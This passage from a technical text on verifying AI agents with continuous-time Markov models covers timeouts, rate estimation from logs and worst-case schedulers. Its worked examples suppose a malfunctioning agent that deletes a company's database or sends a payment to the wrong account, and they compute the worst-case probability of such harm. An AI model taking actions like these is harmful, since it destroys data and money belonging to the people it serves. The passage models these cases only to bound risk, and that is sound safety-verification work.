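The same thing can happen with harm. Suppose an agent has prepared a payment to the wrong account, and its software sends the payment after exactly ten seconds unless someone cancels it. If nobody cancels it, the probability of harm is 0 within 8 seconds and 1 within 12 seconds. An exponential wait with a mean of ten seconds gives 0.55 and 0.70. If the highest allowed probability of harm is 0.6, the exponential model gives the correct result for both time limits. With a limit of 0.5, it wrongly shows the 8-second requirement as violated, and with a limit of 0.75, it wrongly shows the 12-second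 requirement as satisfied.

### Replacing one state by several stages

A phase-type distribution is the distribution of the time a small CTMC takes to reach an absorbing state. If engineers use one to approximate a non-exponential wait, the model remains a CTMC and uniformization still works. For a fixed delay m, PRISM's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends an Erlang distribution, which has k exponential stages in a row. Each stage has rate k/m, so the total time has mean m and standard deviation m/√k.

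For the ten-second payment timeout, this gives:

| Stages k | Rate of each stage, per second | Standard deviation | Payment sent within 8 s | Payment sent within 12 s | Mean ticks per hour at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 s | 0.55 | 0.70 | 360 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.2 s | 0.28 | 0.76 | 3,600 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 s | 0.017 | 0.97 | 36,000 |
| exact timeout | none | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |

The number of stages the engineer needs depends on how close the horizon is to the timeout. Ten stages approximate the timeout poorly at 8 or 12 seconds, but they cut the probability that it is still running after 30 seconds from 0.05 to about 0.000007.

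The model needs k copies of every state in which the timeout is running. According to PRISM's page, 1,000 stages make a model about 1,000 times larger. Adding stages can also raise the uniformization rate q, which has to be at least k/10 per second here. If the timeout is the fastest part of the model, the number of states and the number of ticks both grow with k, so 100 stages take about 10,000 times as much computation as one. Halving the standard deviation then takes four times as many stages and 16 times as much computation. If another state already has an exit rate above 10 per second, using 100 stages increases the number of states but not q.

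Long-tailed waits take fewer states to approximate. Two parallel states are enough to match both latencies from *SPORK*. Nine calls in ten go to a fast state with a mean of 1.5 seconds, and the tenth goes to a slow state with a mean of 101 seconds. When a call begins, the expected wait is about 11 seconds. If the call is still running after ten seconds, it is almost certainly a slow one, and the expected remaining wait is about 100 seconds. Matching two percentiles doesn't guarantee a good fit elsewhere, so the engineer should compare the whole curve with the log.

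Paterson and Calinescu add stages only where they affect the formula. A state that no successful run visits keeps its exponential wait. If every successful run passes through a state exactly once, its minimum delay needs no stages, because a program can subtract that delay from the time limit. Their method reduced prediction errors by 84 to 90 percent for the travel application and by 95 to 97 percent for a university's IT support system. It requires the components' execution times to be independent, and they would not be independent for an agent whose tools all slow down when a shared server is busy.

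### Exact timers and semi-Markov chains

Fixed delays are a typical case in which phase-type approximation has a large error unless it adds very many states, according to *Efficient Timeout Synthesis in Fixed-Delay CTMC Using Policy Iteration* (2016). The alternative is to model the true waiting time directly.

In a semi-Markov chain, the stay in a state can have any distribution, and the distribution can depend on which state comes next. *From Tracepoints to Timeliness* (2025) uses such chains to predict the running time of software. The probability of harm still follows an integral equation like the one for CTMCs. For a state outside harm,

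> F(s,t) = ∫₀ᵗ Σ P(s,s′) · f(s,s′,x) · F(s′, t−x) dx

where f(s,s′,x) is the probability density of a stay of length x before a move from s to s′. *Beyond memoryless distributions* studies how to check CSL formulas on these chains. Uniformization in its usual form no longer applies, because there is no constant rate at which the chain leaves a state. The program has to solve the integrals on a grid of times, with the costs described earlier.

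A semi-Markov chain restarts its clock at every move, so it can't represent a timer that keeps running while the agent does other things. The robot that leaves the stove on has such a timer, since its ten minutes continue through every errand. *Extension of PRISM by Synthesis of Optimal Timeouts in Fixed-Delay CTMC* (Korenčiak, Řehák and Farmadin, 2016) adds such timers to a CTMC. In its example, a disk drive goes to sleep and a two-second timer starts. If a request arrives after 1.5 seconds, the drive changes state but the timer continues, with half a second left.

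Their version of PRISM computes expected totals, such as the energy the drive uses before it reaches a target state, but not the probability of harm within a time limit. It also allows only one active timer per state.

Reviews at fixed clock times need no special model. A program can run uniformization up to the next review, move the probabilities to the states where the review puts the agent, and continue. The only numerical errors are truncation and rounding.

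### Steps with stated durations

Another way to include durations is to state how long each step takes in whole time units. Laroussinie and Sproston, in *Model Checking Durational Probabilistic Systems*, extend the logic of Hansson and Jonsson, in which every transition takes one unit, to transitions of any whole-number length. Let f(s,i) be the probability of harm from state s with i units left. If the transition out of s takes d units, then

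> f(s,i) = Σ P(s,s′) · f(s′, i − d)

with f equal to 1 in harm states and to 0 whenever i is negative. This is the step-bounded recursion with d in place of 1, so a bound on the until now limits time.

Suppose every stay of the three-state agent lasts exactly its mean in the CTMC, which is 100 units in normal and one unit in risky, with a unit of 36 seconds. A round takes 101 units, so nine visits to risky finish within ten hours, and the probability of harm is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 0.086. The tenth visit ends six minutes after the ten-hour mark, and the probability then jumps to 0.096. In the CTMC, it rises smoothly from 0.094 to 0.095 over those six minutes. A requirement that the probability of harm within ten hours be at most 0.09 therefore holds for the agent with fixed durations but not for the CTMC.

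Laroussinie and Sproston also let the engineer give a range for a duration without saying how likely each value is, and the harm requirement must hold for every choice within the range. They prove that if the system has no intermediate states during a step, only the shortest and longest durations matter for upper and lower time limits. If each stay in normal takes between 50 and 150 units, the agent makes between 6 and 19 visits to risky in ten hours. The probability of harm then lies between 0.059 and 0.17, so the engineer has to compare 0.17 with the threshold.

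Long durations add no states in this method, but the program runs one round of calculation for each time unit up to the limit. A one-hour limit measured in milliseconds takes 3.6 million rounds.

### Random time limits

The horizon itself may be uncertain, for example if the agent runs until its user closes the session. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Pacheco (2002), in *Model Checking CSL Until Formulae with Random Time Bounds*, extend CSL so that the limit on an until can be a random variable, such as one with a uniform, gamma or Pareto distribution. Uniformization needs only new weights. If g(x) is the probability density of a session of length x, the weight for k ticks is

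> ∫₀^∞ Poisson(k; qx) · g(x) dx

This is the ordinary Poisson weight averaged over all session lengths. Once a program has computed these weights, the rest of the calculation takes as much computation as it does for a fixed limit. *Model Checking Expected Time and Expected Reward Formulae with Random Time Bounds* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Pacheco, 2006) applies random limits to averages, such as the expected time spent in a set of states.

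Here are the results for the three-state agent with four kinds of session, all with a mean length of ten hours:

| Session length | Probability of harm per session |
|---|---|
| always 10 hours | 0.094 |
| uniform between 0 and 20 hours | 0.093 |
| exponential | 0.090 |
| 6 minutes in nine cases out of ten, otherwise 99.1 hours | 0.063 |

Variation in session length lowers the risk here because the probability of harm rises more slowly as a session goes on. A session of 99.1 hours is about ten times as long as the average one but only 6.6 times as risky. If harm became likely only after 50 hours, say because a log file filled the disk, variation would raise the risk, because some sessions could last that long, while a ten-hour session would end well before then.

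### Estimating the rates

A rate is usually estimated from a log as n/t, where n is the number of moves and t is the total time spent in the state they leave. Unfinished stays should count towards t. Suppose 90 tool calls finish after 1.5 seconds on average, and a timeout cuts off another 10 after 60 seconds each. The estimated completion rate is 90/135 = 0.67 per second if t includes only the finished calls, but 90/735 = 0.12 per second if it includes all 100.

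A rate estimated from fewer events is less certain. In 1,000 hours of logs, with a restart after each harm, the three-state agent visits the risky state about 990 times but spends only 9.9 hours there and causes harm about ten times. With exactly ten harms, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate from risky to harm is 0.48 to 1.86 per hour. If the other rates are exact, the probability of harm within ten hours is between 0.047 and 0.17, so the log is not enough to determine whether the agent meets a threshold of 0.1. Narrowing the interval for the rate to about 6 percent on either side of the estimate would take about 1,000 harms, or 100,000 hours of logs.

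When harm is rare, a relative error in the rate from risky to harm causes almost the same relative error in the harm probability. Let λ be that rate, and let X be the time the agent would spend in the risky state within the horizon if harm never interrupted it. The harm probability is the average of 1 − e^(−λX). If λX is small, this is nearly λ times the mean of X, so a 10 percent error in λ causes an error of about 10 percent in the harm probability. The relative error in the harm probability can't exceed the relative error in λ, because the curve 1 − e^(−λX) flattens as λ grows.

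For the agent with a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, a 10 percent increase in the rate raises the ten-hour probability from 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The same increase raises the original agent's probability from 0.094 to 0.103, which is enough to fail a threshold of 0.1. A truncation tolerance of 10⁻⁶ is negligible compared with that difference of 0.009. Errors can also multiply. If harm requires three rare moves in a row and all three rates are 10 percent too low, the computed probability is about 27 percent too low.

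### Rates for harms that have never happened

If a log of length t contains no harm, n/t is zero, which is not a safe estimate of the harm rate. The 95 percent upper confidence limit on the rate is about 3/t. To show that harm occurs at most 10⁻⁸ times per hour, an engineer would need 300 million harmless hours, or 34,000 years. Ten thousand identical agents could log those hours in 3.4 years, but any update that affected the harm rate would restart the count.

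In *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023) supplement such data with expert judgement. For an event that has never occurred, the engineer states only how likely the rate is to lie in each of a few ranges. Their method then takes every prior distribution that fits those probabilities, updates it on the time observed without the event, and finds the lowest and highest expected rates that result.

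The result depends heavily on how much doubt the engineer admits. Suppose the engineer assigns 88 percent probability to a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour, 10 percent to a rate between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, and 2 percent to anything higher. Zhao and colleagues use similar percentages for catastrophic damage by an underwater robot. After 1,000 hours without harm, the highest expected rate is still about 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, almost entirely because of the 2 percent. After a million hours without harm, it is 2.6 × 10⁻⁸.

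For regular events, Zhao and colleagues treat a prior guess λ₀ of the rate as if it came from t₀ hours of observation. After n events in t hours, the new estimate is (n + t₀λ₀)/(t + t₀). The engineer can give ranges for both λ₀ and t₀. If the guess is between 0.5 and 2 per hour and counts as five hours of data, the estimate after the ten harms in 9.9 hours is between 0.84 and 1.34 per hour.

That range is narrower than the confidence interval because it covers only disagreement about the prior guess, not chance variation in the number of harms logged. If all the experts agreed on one guess, the range would shrink to a single number, however short the log was.

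In their simulation, the robot inspects and cleans the anchor chains of floating wind turbines. Before each cleaning attempt, it updates the rates and checks a CTMC whose rates are ranges. The probability of damage must stay at or below 5 percent, and the robot must not run out of energy. At one chain, all eight possible plans met the requirements before the first attempt, seven after one failure, and five after two. The third attempt succeeded.

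### From uncertain rates to a verdict

In *Sampling-Based Verification of CTMCs with Uncertain Rates*, Badings, Jansen and colleagues (2022) draw many sets of rates from a prior distribution and compute the probability of interest for each set. The rates may depend on each other, for example if a slow server delays several tools. They use the results to derive a region that is likely to contain the probability for a new draw, at a confidence level the user chooses. In a simple version, the engineer draws 299 sets and notes the highest harm probability. With 95 percent confidence, at most 1 percent of further draws would exceed it. This guarantee covers only draws from the prior, so it doesn't help if the prior excludes the agent's true rates.

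*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) does something similar in discrete time. It fits Markov chains to recorded runs of LLM agents, calculates intervals for the transition probabilities, and propagates those intervals to the reliability results.

By contrast, *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (2025) uses a single estimate for each parameter. Its framework, ULTIMATE, links several models so that one model's result can be a parameter in another. It can estimate other parameters from logs, either as plain averages or by combining the data with a prior guess. In the main example, a robot helps a person with restricted mobility put on a coat. A CTMC gives the probability that the robot picks up the coat within 90 seconds, and two DTMCs describe how well the robot recognises whether the person is content. These results are used in a decision model to choose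 whether the robot dresses the person slowly or quickly. The whole check takes about three seconds.

The rate for picking up the coat comes from the mean of observed durations, the first three of which are 47, 92 and 61 seconds. Suppose these three are typical, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, and the robot retries after every failure. The CTMC then gives a probability of 0.66 that the robot has the coat within 90 seconds. If each attempt instead takes one of the three observed times with equal probability, the probability is 0.53, because two attempts take at least 94 seconds and so only the first can succeed in time.

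## What changes when the agent chooses its actions?

The time-bounded calculations so far have used CTMCs, in which fixed rates determine what can happen next in every state, so there are no actions to choose. An AI agent usually has several possible actions, and a harm requirement should hold whichever one it takes. The model checker therefore finds the scheduler with the highest probability of harm and compares that probability with the threshold p.

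In discrete time, letting the agent choose its actions requires one small change to the step-bounded algorithm. In continuous time, the highest probability also depends on whether the scheduler can use a clock and whether it can replace an action that the agent has already started.

### The worst action within k steps

For an MDP, let xₖ(s) be the highest probability of harm within k steps from state s. It is 1 if s is a harm state. In every other state, x₀(s) = 0 and

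> xₖ(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s,a,s′) · xₖ₋₁(s′)

where P(s,a,s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Only the maximum is new, and each round now needs one multiplication for every transition of every action. Baheri and Wei's limit for all controllers comes from a recursion of this kind.

Suppose a malfunctioning agent has reached a company's database server and can take one of two actions. Under action a, it tries to delete the database immediately. This works with probability 0.5, and otherwise the server locks the agent out for good. Under action b, the agent first obtains administrator rights and then deletes the database, which always works but takes two steps.

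With one step left, the probability of harm is 0.5 under a and 0 under b. With two or more steps left, it is still 0.5 under a but 1 under b. The recursion therefore picks a for k = 1 and b for every larger k.

A scheduler that always takes the same action in the same state can miss this worst case. If the agent is equally likely to arrive with one step left or with two, always taking *a* or always taking *b* gives a harm probability of 0.5. Taking *a* with one step left and *b* with two gives 0.75.

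### Clocks and commitments

In a continuous-time Markov decision process (CTMDP), every action has its own rates. If the scheduler picks action a in state s, the agent waits an exponentially distributed time with exit rate E(s,a) and then moves to s′ with probability P(s,a,s′). A CTMDP with only one action in each state is a CTMC.

*Efficient Computation of Time-Bounded Reachability Probabilities in Uniform Continuous-Time Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Haverkort and colleagues, 2004) classifies schedulers by the information they use. The simplest use only the current state. Others also use the number of moves so far or the order of the states visited. Only timed schedulers also use the time of each move.

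Schedulers also differ in when a choice becomes final (Butkova, Hatefi and colleagues, 2015, *Optimal Continuous Time Markov Decisions*). An early scheduler commits to an action on entering a state, while a late scheduler can change the action at any time during the stay. Early choice fits an agent that can't cancel a tool call once it has started, and late choice fits one that can abandon a call and start another.

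### The database server with a deadline

Suppose every move at the database server takes one minute on average, whichever action the agent takes. Let r be the number of minutes left when the agent arrives. If it commits to one action, the probability of harm before the deadline is

> action a: ½ · (1 − e^(−r))
>
> action b: 1 − e^(−r) · (1 + r)

Actions a and b are equally dangerous when e^r = 1 + 2r, which gives r ≈ 1.256 minutes, or about 75 seconds. With less time, a is more dangerous, and with more time, b is. Baier and colleagues get the same equation in an example with slightly different actions.

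A late scheduler switches at a different time, because only the action in force when the agent moves matters. If that action is a, the move causes harm with probability 0.5. If it is b, the agent still needs one more move to cause harm, and with r minutes left, that move comes in time with probability 1 − e^(−r). This exceeds 0.5 when r is above ln 2, or about 0.693 minutes (42 seconds). The worst late scheduler therefore keeps b in force until about 42 seconds before the deadline and then changes to a.

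| Minutes left on arrival | Committed to a | Committed to b | Choice can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.197 | 0.090 | 0.197 |
| 1 | 0.316 | 0.264 | 0.335 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.594 | 0.620 |
| 4 | 0.491 | 0.908 | 0.912 |

With one minute left, an early scheduler, which has to commit to an action, does more harm with a than with b. A late scheduler starts with b because it can still switch to a. If the probability of harm must be at most 0.33 in this situation, the agent meets the requirement when it has to commit but violates it when it can switch.

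In the integral equation for the time-bounded until, the difference is the position of the maximum. For early choice, the program takes the maximum of the whole integral. For late choice, it takes the maximum inside the integral, separately for each moment x at which the agent might move:

> F(s,t) = ∫₀ᵗ E(s) e^(−E(s)x) · max over a of Σ P(s,a,s′) · F(s′, t−x) dx

*Time-Bounded Reachability in Continuous-Time Markov Decision Processes* (Neuhäußer and Zhang, 2009) proves this equation for models in which all actions available in a state have the same exit rate. It also proves that a late scheduler in such a model needs only the current state and the total time elapsed. Using the rest of the run's history, or choosing actions at random, can't raise the probability further.

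Late choice relies heavily on exponential waiting times. Because they are memoryless, an agent that abandons b after 50 seconds loses no progress. If obtaining administrator rights always took exactly a minute, the agent would lose 50 seconds of progress by abandoning b then.

The agent's speed affects both the worst plan and the probability. If every move becomes ten times faster, the early scheduler's switch comes 7.5 seconds before the deadline instead of 75, so the slow but certain action is more dangerous for nearly the whole period. In the step-bounded version, the switch always comes between one step and two.

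### Without a clock

So far the scheduler's choices could depend on how much time was left. Now suppose the agent takes a minute on average to reach the server, and harm counts if it happens within two minutes of the start. If the scheduler has no clock, its choice on arrival can depend only on the fact that the agent has made one move. That is true in every run, so the scheduler has to treat early and late arrivals alike.

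| Scheduler | Highest probability of harm within two minutes |
|---|---|
| no clock, action a | 0.297 |
| no clock, action b | 0.323 |
| clock, early choice | 0.345 |
| clock, late choice | 0.369 |

With a harm threshold of 0.33, the agent passes if the engineer considers only schedulers without a clock. But an agent that can run shell commands can usually read the system time, and the true worst-case probability of harm is then 0.345 or 0.369, both above the threshold.

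Schedulers without a clock are still worth studying because, when the model is uniform, analysing them takes hardly more computation than analysing a CTMC. A model is uniform if every action in every state has the same exit rate E, as in the database example. The number of moves N within time t then has a Poisson distribution with mean Et, whatever the scheduler does.

The algorithm of Baier and colleagues combines the Poisson weights with the MDP recursion. Harm that arrives at move n counts only if at least n moves happen before the deadline. This gives

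> wₙ(harm) = P(N ≥ n)
>
> wₙ(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s,a,s′) · wₙ₊₁(s′) in every other state

The program starts at the right truncation point, with 0 in all harmless states, and works back to n = 0. The probabilities P(N ≥ n) come from the Fox-Glynn weights. In the example, the agent is at the server after one move. Action a can cause harm at the second move, which gives 0.5 × 0.594 = 0.297, and action b causes it at the third, which gives 0.323.

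Baier and colleagues prove that the result is correct for all schedulers without a clock, up to the truncation tolerance. A scheduler that only counts moves can make harm as likely as one that remembers every state or chooses at random. Compared with a CTMC of the same size, computation grows only in proportion to the number of actions.

Computing the highest harm probability for each number of moves and then averaging the results with the Poisson weights gives an answer that is too high. The highest probability is 0.5 within two moves and 1 within three or more, so the average is 0.5 × 0.271 + 0.323, or about 0.459. No real scheduler can reach this value, because it would have to know on arrival how many more moves would fit in before the deadline.

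### Why self-loops are not enough

Most models of AI agents are not uniform, because a tool call and a human review take different amounts of time. Uniformization makes a CTMC uniform by adding self-loops, which don't change its behavior. In a CTMDP, however, a self-loop can give the scheduler another chance to choose an action.

Baier and colleagues show this with a model in which a scheduler without a clock must pick one of two actions. The probability of reaching the goal within half a time unit is 0.3935 for the first action and 0.3996 for the second. After they add self-loops, a scheduler can start with the second action and switch to the first if a self-loop occurs. This raises the probability to 0.4152, which no scheduler without a clock can reach in the original model. If the goal is harm, the error overstates the risk. It would not make an unsafe system appear safe, but a system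 that meets a limit of 0.41 would appear to exceed it.

In a model that isn't uniform, the sequence of states can also give more information about elapsed time. A run that has passed through three slow states has probably used more time than one that has passed through three fast ones. *Optimal Time-Abstract Schedulers for CTMDPs and Markov Games* (Rabe and Schewe, 2010) proves that an optimal scheduler without a clock exists even for such models. After a limited number of moves, this scheduler no longer needs the history and uses one fixed action in each state. These actions favour reaching the goal in few steps, which makes sense because a run that has already made many moves probably has little time left.

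According to Butkova and colleagues, uniformization doesn't change the highest probability that timed schedulers can achieve, if the program does it correctly. When the scheduler chooses late, the program only has to add self-loops. When the scheduler chooses early, the program also has to add a copy of each state for each action and redirect each self-loop to the copy for its action. The agent is still committed to that action in the copy, so the scheduler can't switch to another. But the recursion with Poisson weights still covers only schedulers without a clock, so it gives a lower bound on the highest probability for timed schedulers.

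### Cutting time into short steps

One way to let the scheduler take time into account is to return to an MDP in which every step lasts a fixed time δ. In each step, the agent leaves state s with probability 1 − e^(−E(s)δ), and the scheduler can base its choice on the number of steps left. The ordinary recursion for t/δ steps then gives the highest probability of harm.

The approximation ignores runs that make two or more moves within one step, so it can only underestimate the harm. Van de Glind, Volk and Willemse (2026), in *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability*, use this bound on the error, where λ is the highest exit rate:

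> 1 − e^(−λt) · (1 + λδ)^(t/δ)

This is the probability that a clock ticking at rate λ ticks at least twice in some step. For the database example with late choice and half-minute steps, the MDP gives 0.277 with an error of at most 0.315. The true value, 0.369, is within that bound, but the bound is too loose to be useful. Reducing it to 0.001 takes about 2,000 steps.

For small δ the bound is close to λ²tδ/2, so keeping the error to at most ε takes about (λt)²/(2ε) steps. This is half as many as the earlier error bound for I + QΔ requires, but a model with the three-state agent's highest exit rate would still need 500 trillion steps for ten hours and an error of 10⁻⁹. The method is therefore impractical for rare harms unless the system is very slow or the time horizon is very short.

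Van de Glind and colleagues apply the method to Markov automata. In some states of these models, the scheduler chooses an action and the system moves on immediately, while in the others time passes and there is nothing to choose. This matches an agent that picks a tool call and then waits for the result. Their models can also include rates known only to within a range, and in one test they check whether a requirement holds for every scheduler and every rate in the range.

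The program's running times follow the formula. For a model with 187 states, one check with an error bound of 0.001 took 0.12 seconds when the uncertain rate was between 1 and 2, and 12.5 seconds when it was between 19 and 20. Reducing the error bound to 0.0001 raised the time for the higher range to 124 seconds. PRISM-PSY, which handles uncertain rates in CTMCs and doesn't need to cut time into steps, was faster on a model of a production line. It took 67 seconds to sort 99.9 percent of the possible rates into those that met the requirement and those that violated it, while the new program had sorted 73.4 percent when it reached its 15-minute limit.

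### Working backwards from the deadline

The worst scheduler in the database example changes its action only once. Miller proved in 1968 that a finite number of changes is always enough, so a program could in principle use a few long intervals instead of millions of short steps.

Buchholz, Hahn and colleagues build on Miller's result in *Model Checking Algorithms for CTMDPs* (2011). Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline. It picks the currently most harmful action in each state, keeps these choices fixed for an interval, and uses uniformization to compute the probabilities at the interval's start. Because a real scheduler could make these choices, this gives a lower bound on the maximum probability of harm. For an upper bound, the algorithm lets the choices depend on the number of moves still to come. If the two bounds are too far apart, it shortens the interval.

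The algorithm was tested on a model with a quick, risky route to the goal and a slow, reliable one with 30 stages. Within 4 time units, the highest probability of reaching the goal is 0.672 for timed schedulers and 0.584 for schedulers without a clock. Within 7 time units, the difference shrinks to 0.983 against 0.978. For the longer horizon and an accuracy of 10⁻⁶, the algorithm needed 68,876 iterations and 1.5 seconds. A method with fixed time steps would need an estimated 70 million iterations.

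In this model, each further decimal digit of accuracy takes six to nine times as many iterations, whereas for a CTMC a smaller tolerance adds few ticks.

In another test, a clock made almost no difference to the result. The model is a cluster of workstations with a single repair unit, and the scheduler chooses which broken component to repair next. With 16 workstations in each half of the cluster, the highest probability that service quality drops within 500 hours is 0.038133 with a clock and 0.038132 without one, a difference within the tolerance. For the largest version, with 597,010 states and a horizon of 5,000 hours, the calculation took 34 minutes with a clock and 40 seconds without one.

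The shorter time was possible only because the cluster model is uniform. Buchholz and colleagues also used an algorithm for schedulers without a clock that works on non-uniform models too, and it was between 100 and 100,000 times slower than their timed method. So ruling out clocks doesn't always make the calculation easier.

### Using ticks as a clock

Unif+, an algorithm by Butkova and colleagues, uses no time intervals. It raises the uniformization rate q until a scheduler can tell how much time has passed by counting ticks. After 5 ticks at a rate of 0.5 per minute, ten minutes have passed on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 minutes. After 100 ticks at a rate of 10 per minute, the average is the same but the standard deviation is only one minute.

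For each q, the program computes a lower bound from schedulers that count ticks and an upper bound from imaginary schedulers that know how many ticks are still to come. It doubles q until the bounds are close enough. In the database example with late choice, the first two rounds give:

| Rate q, per minute | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.323 | 0.459 |
| 2 | 0.338 | 0.400 |

At q = 2, a scheduler that counts ticks uses b for the second and third ticks and a from the fourth on. The bounds already show that the agent violates a harm threshold of 0.33 and meets one of 0.45. Deciding whether it meets a threshold of 0.37 would require a higher q.

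In a comparison of five algorithms on seven families of models, Unif+ was the fastest in 240 of 251 cases with early choice and in 219 of 336 with late choice. It did less well when the required accuracy was very high. For late choice, Butkova and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which algorithm would be fastest, and suggested running three in parallel and using whichever finishes first.

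A program can also save time by leaving out parts of the model. *Continuous-Time Markov Decisions based on Partial Exploration* (Ashok, Butkova and colleagues, 2018) uses simulated runs to find a small part of a CTMDP that contains nearly all of its behaviour, and analyses only that part. For a harm threshold of 10⁻⁹, the total probability of the runs that leave this part must also be below 10⁻⁹, because otherwise the engineer couldn't rule out that they end in harm.

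### When the worst case equals the threshold

As with CTMCs, all these methods run forever if the highest probability of harm equals p exactly. Aziz and colleagues proved that a program can still settle the question for a CTMC. Their proof extends to schedulers without a clock, because Rabe and Schewe's result reduces the problem for those schedulers to one about a CTMC.

When a timed scheduler changes actions, it can be harder to compare the probability of harm with a threshold. If the agent arrives at the database server with two minutes left, the highest probability of harm with late choice is 1 − e^(−2) · (3.5 − ln 2), or about 0.620. The ln 2 comes from the time at which the scheduler changes to a. The proof for CTMCs relies on the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem, which deals with sums of exponentials whose coefficients are algebraic numbers. Since ln 2 is not algebraic, the theorem doesn't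 rule out that this probability equals a rational threshold.

Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2020), in *On Decidability of Time-Bounded Reachability in CTMDPs*, prove that if Schanuel's conjecture is true, a program can always settle the question. This conjecture in number theory would imply, for example, that no polynomial equation with rational coefficients links ln 2 and e², so the probability above couldn't be rational. Their procedure determines how many times the worst scheduler changes its actions, then compares the resulting probability with the threshold. It also relies on a theorem by Macintyre and Wilkie, for which, they note, nobody had published a complete proof.

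A proof that doesn't assume the conjecture is likely to be difficult. Majumdar and colleagues show that a program that could determine whether the worst scheduler ever changes its actions could also solve the bounded continuous Skolem problem. This problem, which had already been open for many years in 2020, asks whether a solution of a linear differential equation crosses zero within a given time. If the scheduler must use one fixed action in each state, the difficulty disappears, because there are only finitely many such schedulers, and each turns the model into a CTMC.
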